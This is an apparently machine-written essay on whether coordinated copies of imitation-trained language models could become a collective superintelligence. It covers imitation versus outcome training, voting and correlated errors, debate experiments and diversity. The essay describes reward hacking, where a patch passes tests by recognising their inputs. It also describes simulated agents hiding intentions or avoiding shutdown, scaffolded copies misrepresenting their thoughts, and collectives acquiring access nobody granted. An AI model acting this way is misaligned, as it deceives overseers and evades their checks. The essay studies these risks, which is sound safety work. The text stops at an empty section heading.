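# Collective superintelligence from coordinated copies of imitation-trained language models

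## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Developers train it on a very large body of human writing. The trained model can answer questions, write software and follow an argument because people do those things in the writing it was trained on. One copy of a model has roughly the abilities of a knowledgeable but unreliable person. Whoever holds the model can run thousands of copies at once, and ordinary software can assign the work, pass messages between the copies and combine the results.

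The first question is whether a large, well-organised group of such copies could do research or planning beyond any group of humans, even though each copy only imitates human text. The second is whether such a group would be safe. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue a goal hard and take *instrumental steps*, which are actions that help with many different goals, such as gaining resources or access. A model trained only on text has never received a reward for achieving anything, so it has no obvious reason to behave this way. But organising the copies to achieve a goal might give the group such a reason.

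### Training on text and training on results

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in the training text, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.7 if p was 0.5 and about 4.6 if p was 0.01. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole body of text. To generate text, the software around the network picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Cotton-Barratt (2023), in *On the future of language models*, describes the result as a prediction of how a prompt would most likely continue if it came from the same distribution as the training text. This training stage is called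 *pretraining*, and a model that has had no further training is a *base model*.

For example, a language model could be trained in two ways to patch a bug that makes some automatic tests fail.

To train a model by imitation, a developer collects a hundred thousand old bug reports, each with the patch a programmer wrote for it, and trains the model to reproduce those patches token by token. Training doesn't involve running any tests, so a human patch that broke something else counts as much as one that worked, and the model is penalized for writing a better patch than the programmer did.

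To train on outcomes, the developer stops using the human patches. The model writes several patches of its own for each bug, for example sixteen. Software tests each patch and records 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and training makes the passing patches more likely. The formula for the update changes only slightly. For a bug x and a human-written patch y, an imitation step moves the parameters in the direction ∇ log p(y | x). The simplest outcome-based step uses a patch y written by the model and multiplies the gradient by the test result R(y), which gives R(y) · ∇ log p(y | x).

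The difference between imitation and outcome-based training matters in practice. A model can pass the tests by writing a patch that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without fixing anything. Programmers occasionally do this, and a good imitator would do it about as often as they do. Outcome-based training gives the trick full marks whenever the model happens to produce it, so the model learns to use it more often.

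An *imitation-trained model* is trained only to predict or reproduce human-made text, with no reward for results. *Outcome-based training* strengthens whatever behaviour led to a measured result, usually by reinforcement learning (learning from reward). Some outcome-based training looks like imitation. For example, a developer might keep only those of the model's code patches that pass tests, then train the model to imitate them. Every training step is imitation, but the test results determine what the model imitates. Human text is also selected by results, to a lesser degree, because programmers mostly publish the patches that worked. Training on that text still counts as imitation because nobody selected the model's own behaviour by its results.

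### Copies, scaffolds and collectives

Suppose the job is to fix ten thousand bugs across a large piece of software, instead of one. A *copy* is a running instance of the model with its own prompt and context (the text currently available to it). The *scaffold* is the software around the model that writes the prompts, passes on the outputs and calls tools such as the test runner. The copies and scaffold together form a *collective*. Cotton-Barratt compares building a scaffold to setting up a management structure, and fine-tuning (training the model further for a particular use) to on-the-job training.

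A scaffold needs a *manager* to set the subtasks and decide what happens next. The manager can be a fixed program or another copy of the model. An *evaluator* scores what the copies produce, and can be a test suite, a proof checker or a model prompted to grade the output. In a *selection loop*, the scaffold generates candidates, scores them and keeps the best, either once or repeatedly. *Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which one. For example, if at least one of fifty patches is correct for 70 out of 100 bugs, coverage at fifty samples is 70%. *Distillation* is training a model to produce directly what the whole, slower collective produced.

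*Goal-directed optimization* means choosing among options by their predicted or measured effect on a target. A system is *non-agentic* if it does not itself choose its outputs for their effects on the world. A collective can therefore contain goal-directed optimization even if every copy in it is non-agentic, for instance when copies write patches and a separate program keeps whichever one passes the tests. These definitions don't determine whether such a collective is safe.

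### More than a large or fast workforce

The usual term for a superhuman collective, "collective superintelligence", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term gives his definition as a system of many smaller intellects whose performance "across many very general domains" far exceeds "that of any current cognitive system". A collective that beats everyone at finding software bugs does not qualify, because the domains must be many and general. Outperforming any single scientist is not enough either, because laboratories, companies and scientific fields are also cognitive systems.

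Bostrom distinguished collective superintelligence from two other forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster, and a quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 guide for an online reading group on the book, explains how collectives differ from speed superintelligences. Collectives need a task that splits into parallel parts, have more communication overhead, and take longer to finish a single unit of work. For example, someone who worked at ten times human speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one.

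Collective superintelligence is easy to confuse with speed, because copies of a language model can also be fast and cheap. A collective that did ten years of a good research institute's work in a week would change the world a great deal, but if it did nothing the institute could not have done, its advantage would be mostly speed.

A collective's size is not, by itself, a good guide to what it can achieve. Bostrom imagined a planet so populous that 700,000 people of Newton's or Einstein's calibre lived there at the same time, and he expected them to produce new ideas at a tremendous rate. Phil Goetz objected in the comments on *Superintelligence 5* that something like this had already been tried in science. By his own count, using four lists of significant advances, the number of advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed organisation,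 arguing that more scientists produce more work but others in their field cannot absorb it or even notice most of it. Another commenter, who had done early experiments on graphene, thought that the easy discoveries had already been made, and said that each experiment he could still publish was much harder than the last. Goetz had not published his analysis, and counts of "significant" advances partly measure fame, so the size of the drop is somewhat doubtful.

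The two explanations have different implications for a collective of copies. If organisation is the bottleneck, better coordinating software would address it directly, but if the remaining problems are just harder, a million more workers of the same quality may not help much.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, lists parallel work and diversity as advantages that human organisations have beyond their size. Diversity helps because specialists together can do things that a homogeneous group cannot. Copies of one model are about as homogeneous in knowledge as a group can be, and differ only in their prompts, contexts and random sampling. The paper's optimistic view of coordinated agents, which it describes as specialised and generally capable, therefore does not automatically apply to a group of identical imitators.

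### Why the origin of the ability matters

If dangerous drives come from training on outcomes rather than from intelligence itself, it may be possible to build a superhuman system without them. One would take models trained only to imitate people and organise enough of them well enough to produce superhuman research, without any of them having learned goals of its own. If the drives come with intelligence itself, this approach would not avoid them, because any superhuman system would have them however it was built.

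Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2026 that this approach cannot work. He observes that an AI able to invent a new scientific paradigm, or to found and run a company for years, must have some way of finding the rare actions that succeed. He thinks only two ways are known to work in practice. One is imitation, where the system does what it predicts a skilled human would do. The other is what he calls consequentialism, where the system in effect has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, as reinforcement learning and planning algorithms do.

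Byrnes grants that imitation is comparatively safe, because the people whom the model imitates are mostly not ruthless. But he thinks it cannot go far past what people have already done, whereas humans invented science and industry with the brains they had in the Pleistocene and nobody to copy. He concludes that anyone who wants that kind of progress from machines will end up using consequentialist methods, which select actions by their results and are ruthless by default. If such a system is told that it is good for the human to be happy, it looks for whatever maximises the chance of that, including drugging the human by force. Byrnes also argues that a group of models left alone in a sealed box could not keep making progress without some form of selection by results. That argument bears on how a collective keeps what it learns.

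One commenter asked Byrnes for the argument that there are only two sources. Byrnes conceded that conventional programming can also do impressive things, but doubted that it leads to superintelligence. He said that if another promising approach existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is fair evidence about single systems but weaker evidence about collectives, which mix the sources. The copies imitate, a conventional program coordinates them, and a test suite may be used to choose among their outputs.

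Another commenter pointed out that Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, chose its moves entirely by their consequences and never considered bribing a judge. Byrnes accepts that narrow systems can be safe in this way, but he worries that people will want AIs for broader tasks. For a collective, it therefore matters whether there is an evaluator, what it measures, and which actions the collective can choose from.

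Even someone who rejects Byrnes's conclusion can use this division. Whenever a collective outperforms its individual copies, readers can ask whether the gain came from getting more out of human text or from making choices based on results.

### Three places agency could come from

In an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 21 December 2023, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers the related question of where an agent-like system gets its agency when it is built from base models, which are not much like agents themselves. Cotton-Barratt gives three possible sources, which can occur together.

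- The model may be emulating an agent found in its training text. Given a prompt that reads like the diary of a determined entrepreneur, it writes what such a person would do next.
- Training may have selected for agency. If developers keep strengthening whatever performs well on a task, and pursuing goals helps with the task, they will tend to get a model that pursues goals.
- Someone may have built it into the scaffold. The prompt states a goal and requests a plan, and the software turns the answer into new prompts until the plan has been carried out.

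Cotton-Barratt considers emulation mostly a side issue, since he doubts that it would often produce very competent agents. Selection is the source that frightens him, and he prefers agency in the scaffold, where goals and plans stay in readable text. These three sources of agency fit Byrnes's division fairly well. Emulation is imitation, while selection and scaffolding are both consequentialism, which training produces in the first case and a programmer builds in the second.

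The boundaries between them are blurry, as Cotton-Barratt notes. If the copies inside a readable scaffold have already acquired goals through training, they may have an incentive to misrepresent their thoughts. If developers search through many scaffolds for the one that scores best on a fixed task, the search may produce a scaffold with agency that nobody wrote into it.

### Two tests for a mechanism

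Voting, dividing up a task, testing candidates and keeping notes are different mechanisms, and there is no reason to expect the same conclusion about all of them. Two tests help distinguish them.

*Is anything chosen because of its outcome?* The thing chosen could be a patch, a plan, a note or a whole scaffold, and the outcome could be measured or only predicted. A practical check is to imagine changing only the outcome. If a test result flips from pass to fail and the collective then submits a different patch, it is choosing patches because of their outcomes. This check uses the collective's behavior, so it doesn't require knowing why each model writes what it does. An imitation-trained manager that compares three plans and picks the most promising may only be writing what a human manager would have written, but if the scaffold acts on the comparison, the collective has still chosen by predicted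 effect.

*Does that choice persist after the task, in weights, memory or the scaffold?* The question here is whether the collective itself, and not just the code it patched, is different when the next bug arrives. If each selection leaves a trace, later selections can build on all the earlier ones instead of starting afresh. A patch that merely recognises the test inputs is a more serious problem if the collective learns from it than if it just gets through once.

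| What happens with the bug | Chosen because of its outcome? | Does the choice persist? |
|---|---|---|
| One copy writes a patch and the scaffold submits it unchecked | No | No |
| Fifty copies write patches and the scaffold submits one that passes the tests | Yes | No |
| The scaffold also saves a note on what worked, for later copies to read | Yes | In memory |
| The developer trains the next model on the patches that passed | Yes | In weights |
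| The developer tries two hundred scaffolds and keeps the one that fixes most bugs | Yes | In the scaffold |

The answer to the first test can be yes to varying degrees, because picking the best of a million patches is much stronger selection than picking the better of two.

### What each kind of model can be evidence for

Most collectives built in 2025 and 2026 used models that had already received outcome-based training, so experiments with them may provide less evidence about models trained only by imitation than they seem to.

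Base models give the most direct evidence, but even that evidence is imperfect, because the recent web text they are trained on includes output from earlier models, some of which were trained on outcomes.

Tuning a model on demonstrations that people wrote gives it more text to imitate. Tuning on human preferences also rewards it for a measured result, the approval of raters, who compare outputs so that training can strengthen what they liked. A preference-tuned model therefore does not meet the strict definition, but it is closer to an imitator than most of the alternatives because it has not been rewarded for passing tests or finishing long tasks.

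Outcome-trained reasoning models learn to write out long chains of thought by being rewarded for correct answers. They are the most plentiful evidence but the least direct, and people dispute how much the reward has changed them. Byrnes holds that the abilities of language models still come almost entirely from imitation, and a commenter replied that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of their training. Another commenter asked Byrnes whether he would change his mind if models stayed free of psychopathic behaviour even once reinforcement learning dominated their training. Byrnes replied that "dominates" usually refers to the share of computing power, but his argument depends on whether reinforcement learning has diluted the influence of the human text to the point of irrelevance.

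Results from these models are still usable as evidence about pure imitators when the models fail. If a collective of them fails at some kind of research, a collective of pure imitators would probably fail too, except perhaps where success depends on variety among the attempts. If it succeeds, the success may be due to the reward, so it doesn't show that pure imitators would succeed. Similarly, if such a collective starts acquiring access that nobody gave it, the cause may be the coordination or a habit the copies learned in training. Only a comparison with imitation-trained copies in the same scaffold could distinguish the two.

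## One copy: is human level the limit of imitation?

Cotton-Barratt expects the progress of base models to slow somewhere near the best human performance, because they get their abilities by emulating what people write. People who expect AI to go far beyond human ability often argue that there is nothing special about the human level, so a system that approaches it quickly will probably pass it quickly too. Cotton-Barratt thinks this argument fails for base models, and that it is a mistake in principle to extend the trend from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-4 far into the superhuman range.

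He exempts abilities that come from the training procedure itself. A system's ability to learn patterns from text doesn't depend on imitating anyone, so it could pass the human level quickly. The argument for a limit applies to knowledge of the law and good strategic advice, because those come from the text.

### What a base model approximates

Cotton-Barratt distinguishes between the true distribution of human writing, the best model anyone could learn from existing text, and the models developers actually have.

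The true distribution covers what people would write in this world and in close variants of it, including some slightly in the future. Perfect access to it would be very powerful, because it probably contains more implicit knowledge than humanity understands. For example, it would show which scientific theories are plausible next steps from current work. But it would be less useful for radically new technology. Text describing such technology is more likely to be fiction or a mistake than a report from a world that has it, so an accurate predictor would usually continue it as fiction or a mistake.

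The best learnable model is weaker, because it has only the text that exists and a network of feasible size. Suppose a prompt asks for the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one. Cotton-Barratt thinks the true distribution would usually give the correct answer, but the best learnable model would almost always get it wrong. The network produces each token in a single pass, which can use a lot of stored knowledge but has limited capacity to follow a long procedure. Writing out intermediate steps helps because it spreads the work over many passes.

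Actual models are weaker still, since they have less text and fit it less well. Cotton-Barratt compares them to a drunk version of the best learnable model. On this view, a developer can improve a model a lot, but only up to the level of the best learnable one.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2023 that the training task has no limit at human level. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list only had to choose primes and multiply them, which is easy. To predict the factors from the product, a model would have to factor it, which is very hard for large numbers. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage this, but he uses the example to show that predicting text may take more ability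 than producing it.

Ordinary writing has the same property. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, and a model has to predict those results from the preceding text. People make errors without trying, but predicting which error a particular person will make requires a detailed understanding of that person. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that listens to someone inventing nonsense words and gives the next one a probability of 20%. If a weaker predictor gave it 1%, its loss on that word would be about 4.6, compared with 1.6 for the stronger one. Training therefore still favours the stronger predictor, even if both are better at this than any human.

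Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Several commenters objected that nobody performs the task of being a human perfectly either, so the comparison depends on how well each task must be done, and predicting text well enough to pass for a typical person might be easier than being one. Another commenter took him to mean only that optimizing a system for prediction doesn't guarantee it will end up only as competent as a human, which is also true of optimizing it to play chess or calculate digits of pi. Yudkowsky confirmed that this was what he meant.

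The modest claim is correct and compatible with Cotton-Barratt's. It concerns which improvements training favours, and does not settle how many of them a feasible network can achieve. One commenter thought the question had little practical importance by 2024, because developers were already adding synthetic data and training on human ratings. It matters more in practice to someone who wants to avoid outcome-based training.

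### Does a better predictor give better answers?

A model could predict errors very well and still make them. If 30% of a forum's answers to a question are wrong, a perfect predictor of the forum will give a wrong answer 30% of the time when sampled.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a general version of this. Suppose k experts produce the training data, and a randomly chosen expert answers each question x. Expert i gives answer y with probability fᵢ(y | x). The model reaches the lowest possible loss when it outputs the average of these probabilities:

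f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

The expected score is linear in the probabilities, so the model's score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score. If three experts are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, a perfect imitator is right 60% of the time. Training a weak model to predict the experts better can raise its score to 60%, but no higher.

The proof limits the model to the quality of the answers in the text, which can be higher than what the writers could produce if asked. Every answer in Yudkowsky's list of primes is correct, so a perfect predictor of the list would factor every number, although the person who made it could not. A results section is similar, because its writers learned the result by running the experiment. Better prediction therefore gives better answers where the text records a truth that the writer had an easier way to find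 out, but only a more faithful copy of people's guesses where the text records those.

### A chess model that outplayed its training data

The proof assumes that software samples from the model's probabilities unchanged. In practice, the software often lowers a setting called the *temperature*, which shifts probability towards the likeliest options. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If three chess moves have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the software chooses the first 40% of the time at temperature 1, about 90% of the time at 0.1, and practically always at 0.001.

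A model trained on the games of many mediocre players can play better than any of them when sampled at low temperature. Suppose each of a hundred players finds the best move half the time and otherwise makes a mistake that few of the others would make. In the combined data, the best move has a probability of 50% and each mistake has a much lower one. A model that always plays the most likely move is in effect taking a vote among the players, and it makes no mistakes.

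Zhang and colleagues tested this with about a billion human games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained 50-million-parameter transformers, the usual type of network for language models, to predict the next character in a game's written record. They didn't give the models a board, the rules or the players' ratings, and didn't reward them for winning. The three models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The researchers then measured each model's rating in 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings.

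At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicted. Most of the improvement came from a few positions, which fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders. Over 100 games by the 1000-cap model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

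The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training data was less diverse. A player rated 1000 may be something like a noisy player rated 1500, but the same relation doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. They tested this explanation by measuring how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found less variety in the datasets with higher caps. This supports the explanation, but the test covers only three datasets and leaves out most middlegame positions, which rarely repeat. If stronger players mostly overlook the same things, taking a vote among them won't correct those mistakes.

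The vote selects a move because it is likely, regardless of who wins the current game. The gain therefore comes without goal-directed optimization, but it is limited. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not.

### Copying the strongest players

Imitating only the best people did not raise the limit much in one chess experiment. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model, also trained without rewards or search, that beat the *Transcendence* model with the 1500 cap in 163 of 200 games and lost 7. The researchers took a version rated 1890 and trained copies of it further on the games of 14 individual players, ten of them current top players and four historical. Every copy's strength stayed within 40 rating points of where it started, although 13 of the 14 became better at predicting their player's moves, by at most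 3.2 percentage points.

The records contain a grandmaster's moves but not the calculation behind them, and a network that plays without searching ahead can redo little of that calculation. But lack of search can't be the whole explanation, because according to *Chessformer* (2026), transformers trained to reproduce the judgements of strong chess programs can reach grandmaster strength without it. The teacher seems to matter a great deal, and a program can provide far more demonstrations than a grandmaster.

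But many such teachers learned from results. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) starts from a network trained on games that a chess program had played against itself. The network learned to copy how often the program's search had considered each move, and to predict who would win. It is not an imitation-trained model in the sense used here, since nothing it copied was made by people.

Copying had another weakness, even with a strong teacher. The network trained on positions from games played with search, but without search it played less well and reached different positions, which it had practiced less. The researchers addressed this with reinforcement learning from the network's own wins, draws and losses. A base model working on a long task probably has a similar problem, because its own early mistakes can put it in situations that people rarely write about.

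### Knowing more than any one person

The proof about averages also assumes that every expert answers every question equally often, but lawyers write much more about law than cryptographers do. Developers train a language model on nearly everyone's writing, so it can hold more knowledge than any single author. For instance, a model trained on most public code covers more programming languages than any programmer knows, even if specialists are better at a few of them.

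Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, worked out when this helps. For two experts a and b, let r be an expert's expected score on question x, and g the probability that the expert is the one who wrote about x. An exact imitator can beat both experts over the whole test only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

which means that each expert tends to write more about the questions on which they are better than the other. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 10% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mixture, each scores 50%. If both write only about their own subject, a perfect imitator scores 90%, even at temperature 1. But it still does no better on law than the lawyer, and a team of the two people could have matched it.

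The paper tests this on facts about fictional entities, which the models could not have been trained on before. Simulated experts wrote short texts based on what they knew, including their mistakes, and the researchers trained GPT-2 to predict those texts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts but made independent mistakes, the model's accuracy was over 80% at temperature 0 and close to the experts' own at temperature 1. In another experiment, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about the areas they knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

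Combining knowledge was harder. The researchers asked questions that required one fact from each of two areas, where no single expert knew both facts. After training on 80,000 examples of two-step facts within single areas, a language model with a billion parameters answered 34% of these questions correctly, while simple shortcuts would have given 20%. Accuracy rose to over 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step, because each half of the question was then something an expert had written about. This is the most promising result for research, since many discoveries join facts from different fields. Still, both facts were already in the training text, and Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

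It is also unclear how much of this breadth a single prompt can reach. Some knowledge may come out only when the prompt resembles the writing of people who have it. A scaffold could get around this by giving each copy a different prompt. Drawing many samples from a base model and testing them can also get more out of it, but this adds selection by results to imitation. It is a separate question whether a model could keep learning as a scientist does, and Byrnes argues that imitation can't teach it to.

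### Agents inside the predictions

A base model can behave like an agent by emulating one from its training text. People often call the model a *simulator* and the characters it produces *simulacra*. Given the first twenty moves of a game by the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, a model trained on game records would try to continue as Carlsen might. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, would try to win.

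A character in the output can compare plans, hide its intentions or try to avoid being shut down, because a person in its position might. The network need not share the character's goals. It would just as readily write an opponent's plans, or end the story with both of them failing. Prediction training also gives the network no direct incentive to influence its own prompts, since it never writes them during training. But if a scaffold carries out what the character says, the effects are real even if the network has no goal of causing them.

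Output quality also depends on whom the model is predicting. In one anecdote, a model gave a user a poor answer, then gave a better one when the user asked how a very intelligent AI would answer. The first time, the model had continued a text in which a poor answer was likely.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how someone might use this deliberately. It treats a language model as predicting the output of a "camera", the process that collects text from the internet. The prompt is an observation from this camera. The model infers what the world must be like for that text to appear, and predicts what would follow. If the prompt shows a researcher starting a project and then the heading of a report from a year later, the model has to predict what the researcher did in between. With a good enough model, the user would get a year of research without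 waiting a year.

However, the user can only specify what the camera sees. A prompt headed "New York Times" doesn't make the article genuine, because people also write imitations and fiction. Asking for exceptionally good research creates a more serious problem. If the text in the prompt looks too good for a human, the most likely author may be an advanced AI, and the model will predict what that AI would write. If that AI is hostile, more accurate predictions are more dangerous, and the user might not know that the model had switched to predicting an AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to trusting a person who is doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence.

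They propose writing prompts that lead the model to predict humans, which is safer but keeps the output closer to what humans can do. They claim only that careful conditioning is the safest known way to get "human-level and slightly superhuman capabilities" from such models. "Slightly superhuman" here refers to performance on individual tasks, so simulating many such researchers for a long time would not count as raising the system's level. Their claim therefore leaves open what a collective of them could achieve.

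Their case also assumes that the model chooses each output as the best prediction at that point. A model that chose early outputs to make later text easier to predict would be optimizing for an effect of its outputs. Hubinger and colleagues think a simple objective like prediction is the easiest to instil reliably, but they don't claim that training guarantees it.

They apply the same caution to models that reason step by step, where the user needs to know what kind of reasoner the model is predicting at every step. This could be difficult in a collective. Software and other copies write most of what each copy reads, so an accurate predictor may well predict the next passage as if an AI were writing it.

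## Many copies voting and discussing

A chess model that always plays its most likely move in effect takes a vote among the players it imitates. A scaffold can make the vote explicit by giving many copies of a model the same question and submitting the most common answer. It can also let the copies read each other's answers and revise their own before the vote.

### Why a majority can beat its members

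The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 when such a vote helps. Suppose an odd number N of voters answer a yes-or-no question. Each voter is right with probability p, and one voter's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N − k), summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right. For 11 voters who are each right 60% of the time, P is about 75%. For 101 voters it is about 98%, and it approaches certainty as N grows. The effect reverses for voters who are usually wrong. If p is 40%, a majority of 11 is right only 25% of the time, and adding voters makes it worse.

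When copies vote on a question with many possible answers, the right answer wins if it is more common than any single wrong one. If each copy solves a numerical problem only 30% of the time, the right answer can still win if the wrong answers are spread over many different numbers.

### Copies of one model share their mistakes

Copies of one model break the assumption of independence, because they learned from the same text and tend to get the same questions wrong. To see what this costs, write 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let r be the correlation between any two copies. If a single answer has variance σ², the average of N answers has variance

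(σ²/N) · (1 + (N − 1)r).

The average of M independent answers has variance σ²/M. The two variances are equal when

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r),

so N correlated copies carry about as much information as M independent ones. At r = 0.2, 100 copies count as about 4.8, and no number of copies can count as more than 1/r, which is 5. Five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time have a correct majority about 68% of the time. Condorcet's formula promised near-certainty for a hundred.

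Copies that never see each other's answers still make correlated errors, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 yes-or-no questions. Each copy has a 75% chance of being right on 70 of them, but only a 25% chance on the other 30, which touch a common misconception. Each copy therefore averages 60%. A vote among thousands of copies gets nearly all of the 70 right and nearly all of the 30 wrong, so it scores about 70%, and adding more copies doesn't raise the score further. The correlation between two copies' errors over the whole test is about 0.22, although the copies err independently on any one question.

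A vote among many copies returns the answer the model gives most often. A correct answer that only a few copies give loses the vote, even if a test suite or proof checker could pick it out. An imitation-trained model's most common answer is roughly the one that the people it predicts would write most often. If those people share a misconception, adding copies only makes the vote return it more consistently.

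### Thirty copies in a debate

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how quickly teams reach a ceiling like this. Maximilien Ringelmann found in an early study of human labour that people pulling together each contribute less than they would alone. The researchers let the correlation change with team size, as r = c · N^(−β). If N_eff is the number of independent copies that a team is worth, the formula above becomes

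N_eff / N = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1) · N^(−β)).

The parameter β predicts whether adding more copies keeps helping. If β is 0, the correlation doesn't fall as copies are added, and the team is never worth more than 1/c copies. If β is between 0 and 1, the team's worth keeps growing, but only about as fast as N^β / c. If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to the team's size.

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer trained further after pretraining. Teams of up to 30 copies answered 1,017 word problems with numerical answers and two sets of hard four-choice questions. Each copy answered alone and then revised its answer twice. Before each revision, copies in the debate condition saw the other copies' answers, copies in the self-correction condition saw only their own previous answer, and copies in the placebo condition saw text of the same length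 that answered unrelated questions.

In debates, β was close to 0 on all three tests. The ceilings were about 1.2, 1.8 and 1.2 effective copies, so thirty debating copies gave hardly more variety than one or two. Without debate, the multiple-choice tests still had ceilings, but on the word problems β was about 0.25 and thirty copies counted as about six effective copies. If that trend held far beyond the number of copies tested, a thousand copies would count as roughly 17.

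These counts measure how varied the answers are. Thirty copies that all give the same correct answer count as one, so a low count isn't always a failure. Qwen3-8B, a small model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, got 87% of one multiple-choice test right on its own, and five debating copies counted as 1.02. On the word problems, answers vary partly because many different wrong numbers are possible. When Bertalanič and Fortuna looked only at whether answers were right or wrong, every word-problem condition had a ceiling.

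On the word problems, revision raised accuracy from about 10% to between 26% and 28%. Self-correction gained 18.2 percentage points and debate gained 16.4. The placebo also produced the same spread of answers as self-correction. The copies probably benefited from reconsidering the problem and got little from each other. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many prompt tokens per effective copy.

A simple model of conformity explains why the copies' answers become less varied as they debate. Each time a dissenting copy reads an answer that matches the most common one, it adopts that answer with some probability a. After it has read k others in each of t rounds, about (1 − a)^(kt) of the original disagreement remains. If a is 5%, reading ten others for three rounds leaves about 21%. Adding peers should then have the same effect as adding rounds, and in the experiments it mostly did, except in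 single-round debates. Conforming made the copies more accurate on balance, since more of them switched from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but once they all agree, voting can't correct the errors that remain.

### Would different copies do better?

Mixing three model families in one team lowered the correlation. The ceiling rose from about 1.2 to 1.9 on one multiple-choice test, from 1.2 to 1.8 on the other, and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the word problems. β stayed near 0, so diversity raised the ceiling without removing it, although the abstract of the Ringelmann paper says that such teams escape the hard ceiling.

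Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, argue that a team's outputs can at most remove all the initial uncertainty about the answer, but that teams stall before then because each further output mostly repeats earlier ones. The paper counts *effective channels*, which are lines of reasoning that don't duplicate each other. If each channel supplies a missing piece of evidence with probability α, the uncertainty left after K channels is at most (1 − α)^K of the original. With α = 0.3, that is at most 17% after five channels and 3% after ten. The formula assumes that every new channel has a fresh chance of supplying the missing evidence, which isn't true when all the copies share the same gap.

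In the paper's tests on seven benchmarks with Qwen, Llama and Mistral models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two diverse agents matched or beat sixteen identical ones. Giving voters different personas in their prompts helped less. With sixteen voters, it raised accuracy from 89.7% to 92.1% on school mathematics and from 84.9% to 88.9% on science questions. The groups with and without personas both used all three models, so the comparison doesn't show how much personas help copies of one model. The paper calls the three models "base models", apparently meaning the models the agents run on, whether or not those models had further training.

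*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) makes the most ambitious case for diverse collectives. The two philosophers argue that major discoveries come from groups whose members think differently, and they give three reasons.

- A diverse group searches more of the space of possible solutions, because one member can continue from where another gets stuck.
- It keeps unpopular ideas alive for longer. Doctors blamed stomach acid for peptic ulcers for decades, and an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept working on the bacterial theory, which turned out to be correct.
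- It can contain both cautious members and reckless ones, whereas a single researcher has to compromise between accuracy and boldness.

They add that AI systems would avoid much of what disagreement costs people, such as friction between colleagues and years of delay.

Singer and Garzino Demo doubt that one model can simulate a diverse team by playing devil's advocate. If its training data has a gap about some chemical interaction, the critics it simulates will have the same gap. But they also count random sampling and different prompts as real, if weaker, sources of diversity. A copy prompted to reason as an economist may produce a point that a copy prompted to reason as a political theorist misses. These two views are consistent if a prompt changes which knowledge a copy uses but can't add knowledge that the model lacks.

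The experiments support the doubt more than the hope, but they haven't tested the most relevant case, which is a base model prompted to imitate different writers. A base model imitates millions of writers who make different mistakes, so its copies might be more varied than those of an instruction-tuned model. At best, the copies would be about as diverse as the writers, and nearly all of them would still share the beliefs that nearly all the writers held.

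Anyone who wants a collective without goals faces another difficulty, because diversity supplies candidate solutions but something still has to judge them. Experiments settled the ulcer dispute by showing which side was right. The best-known theorem in favour of diverse groups, by Lu Hong and Scott Page, similarly assumes that every member can tell when someone else's solution is better. Singer and Garzino Demo would also keep AI systems diverse by rewarding successful contrarians and giving teams partly conflicting objectives. If developers did this through training, the copies would no longer be pure imitators.

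### When more discussion makes things worse

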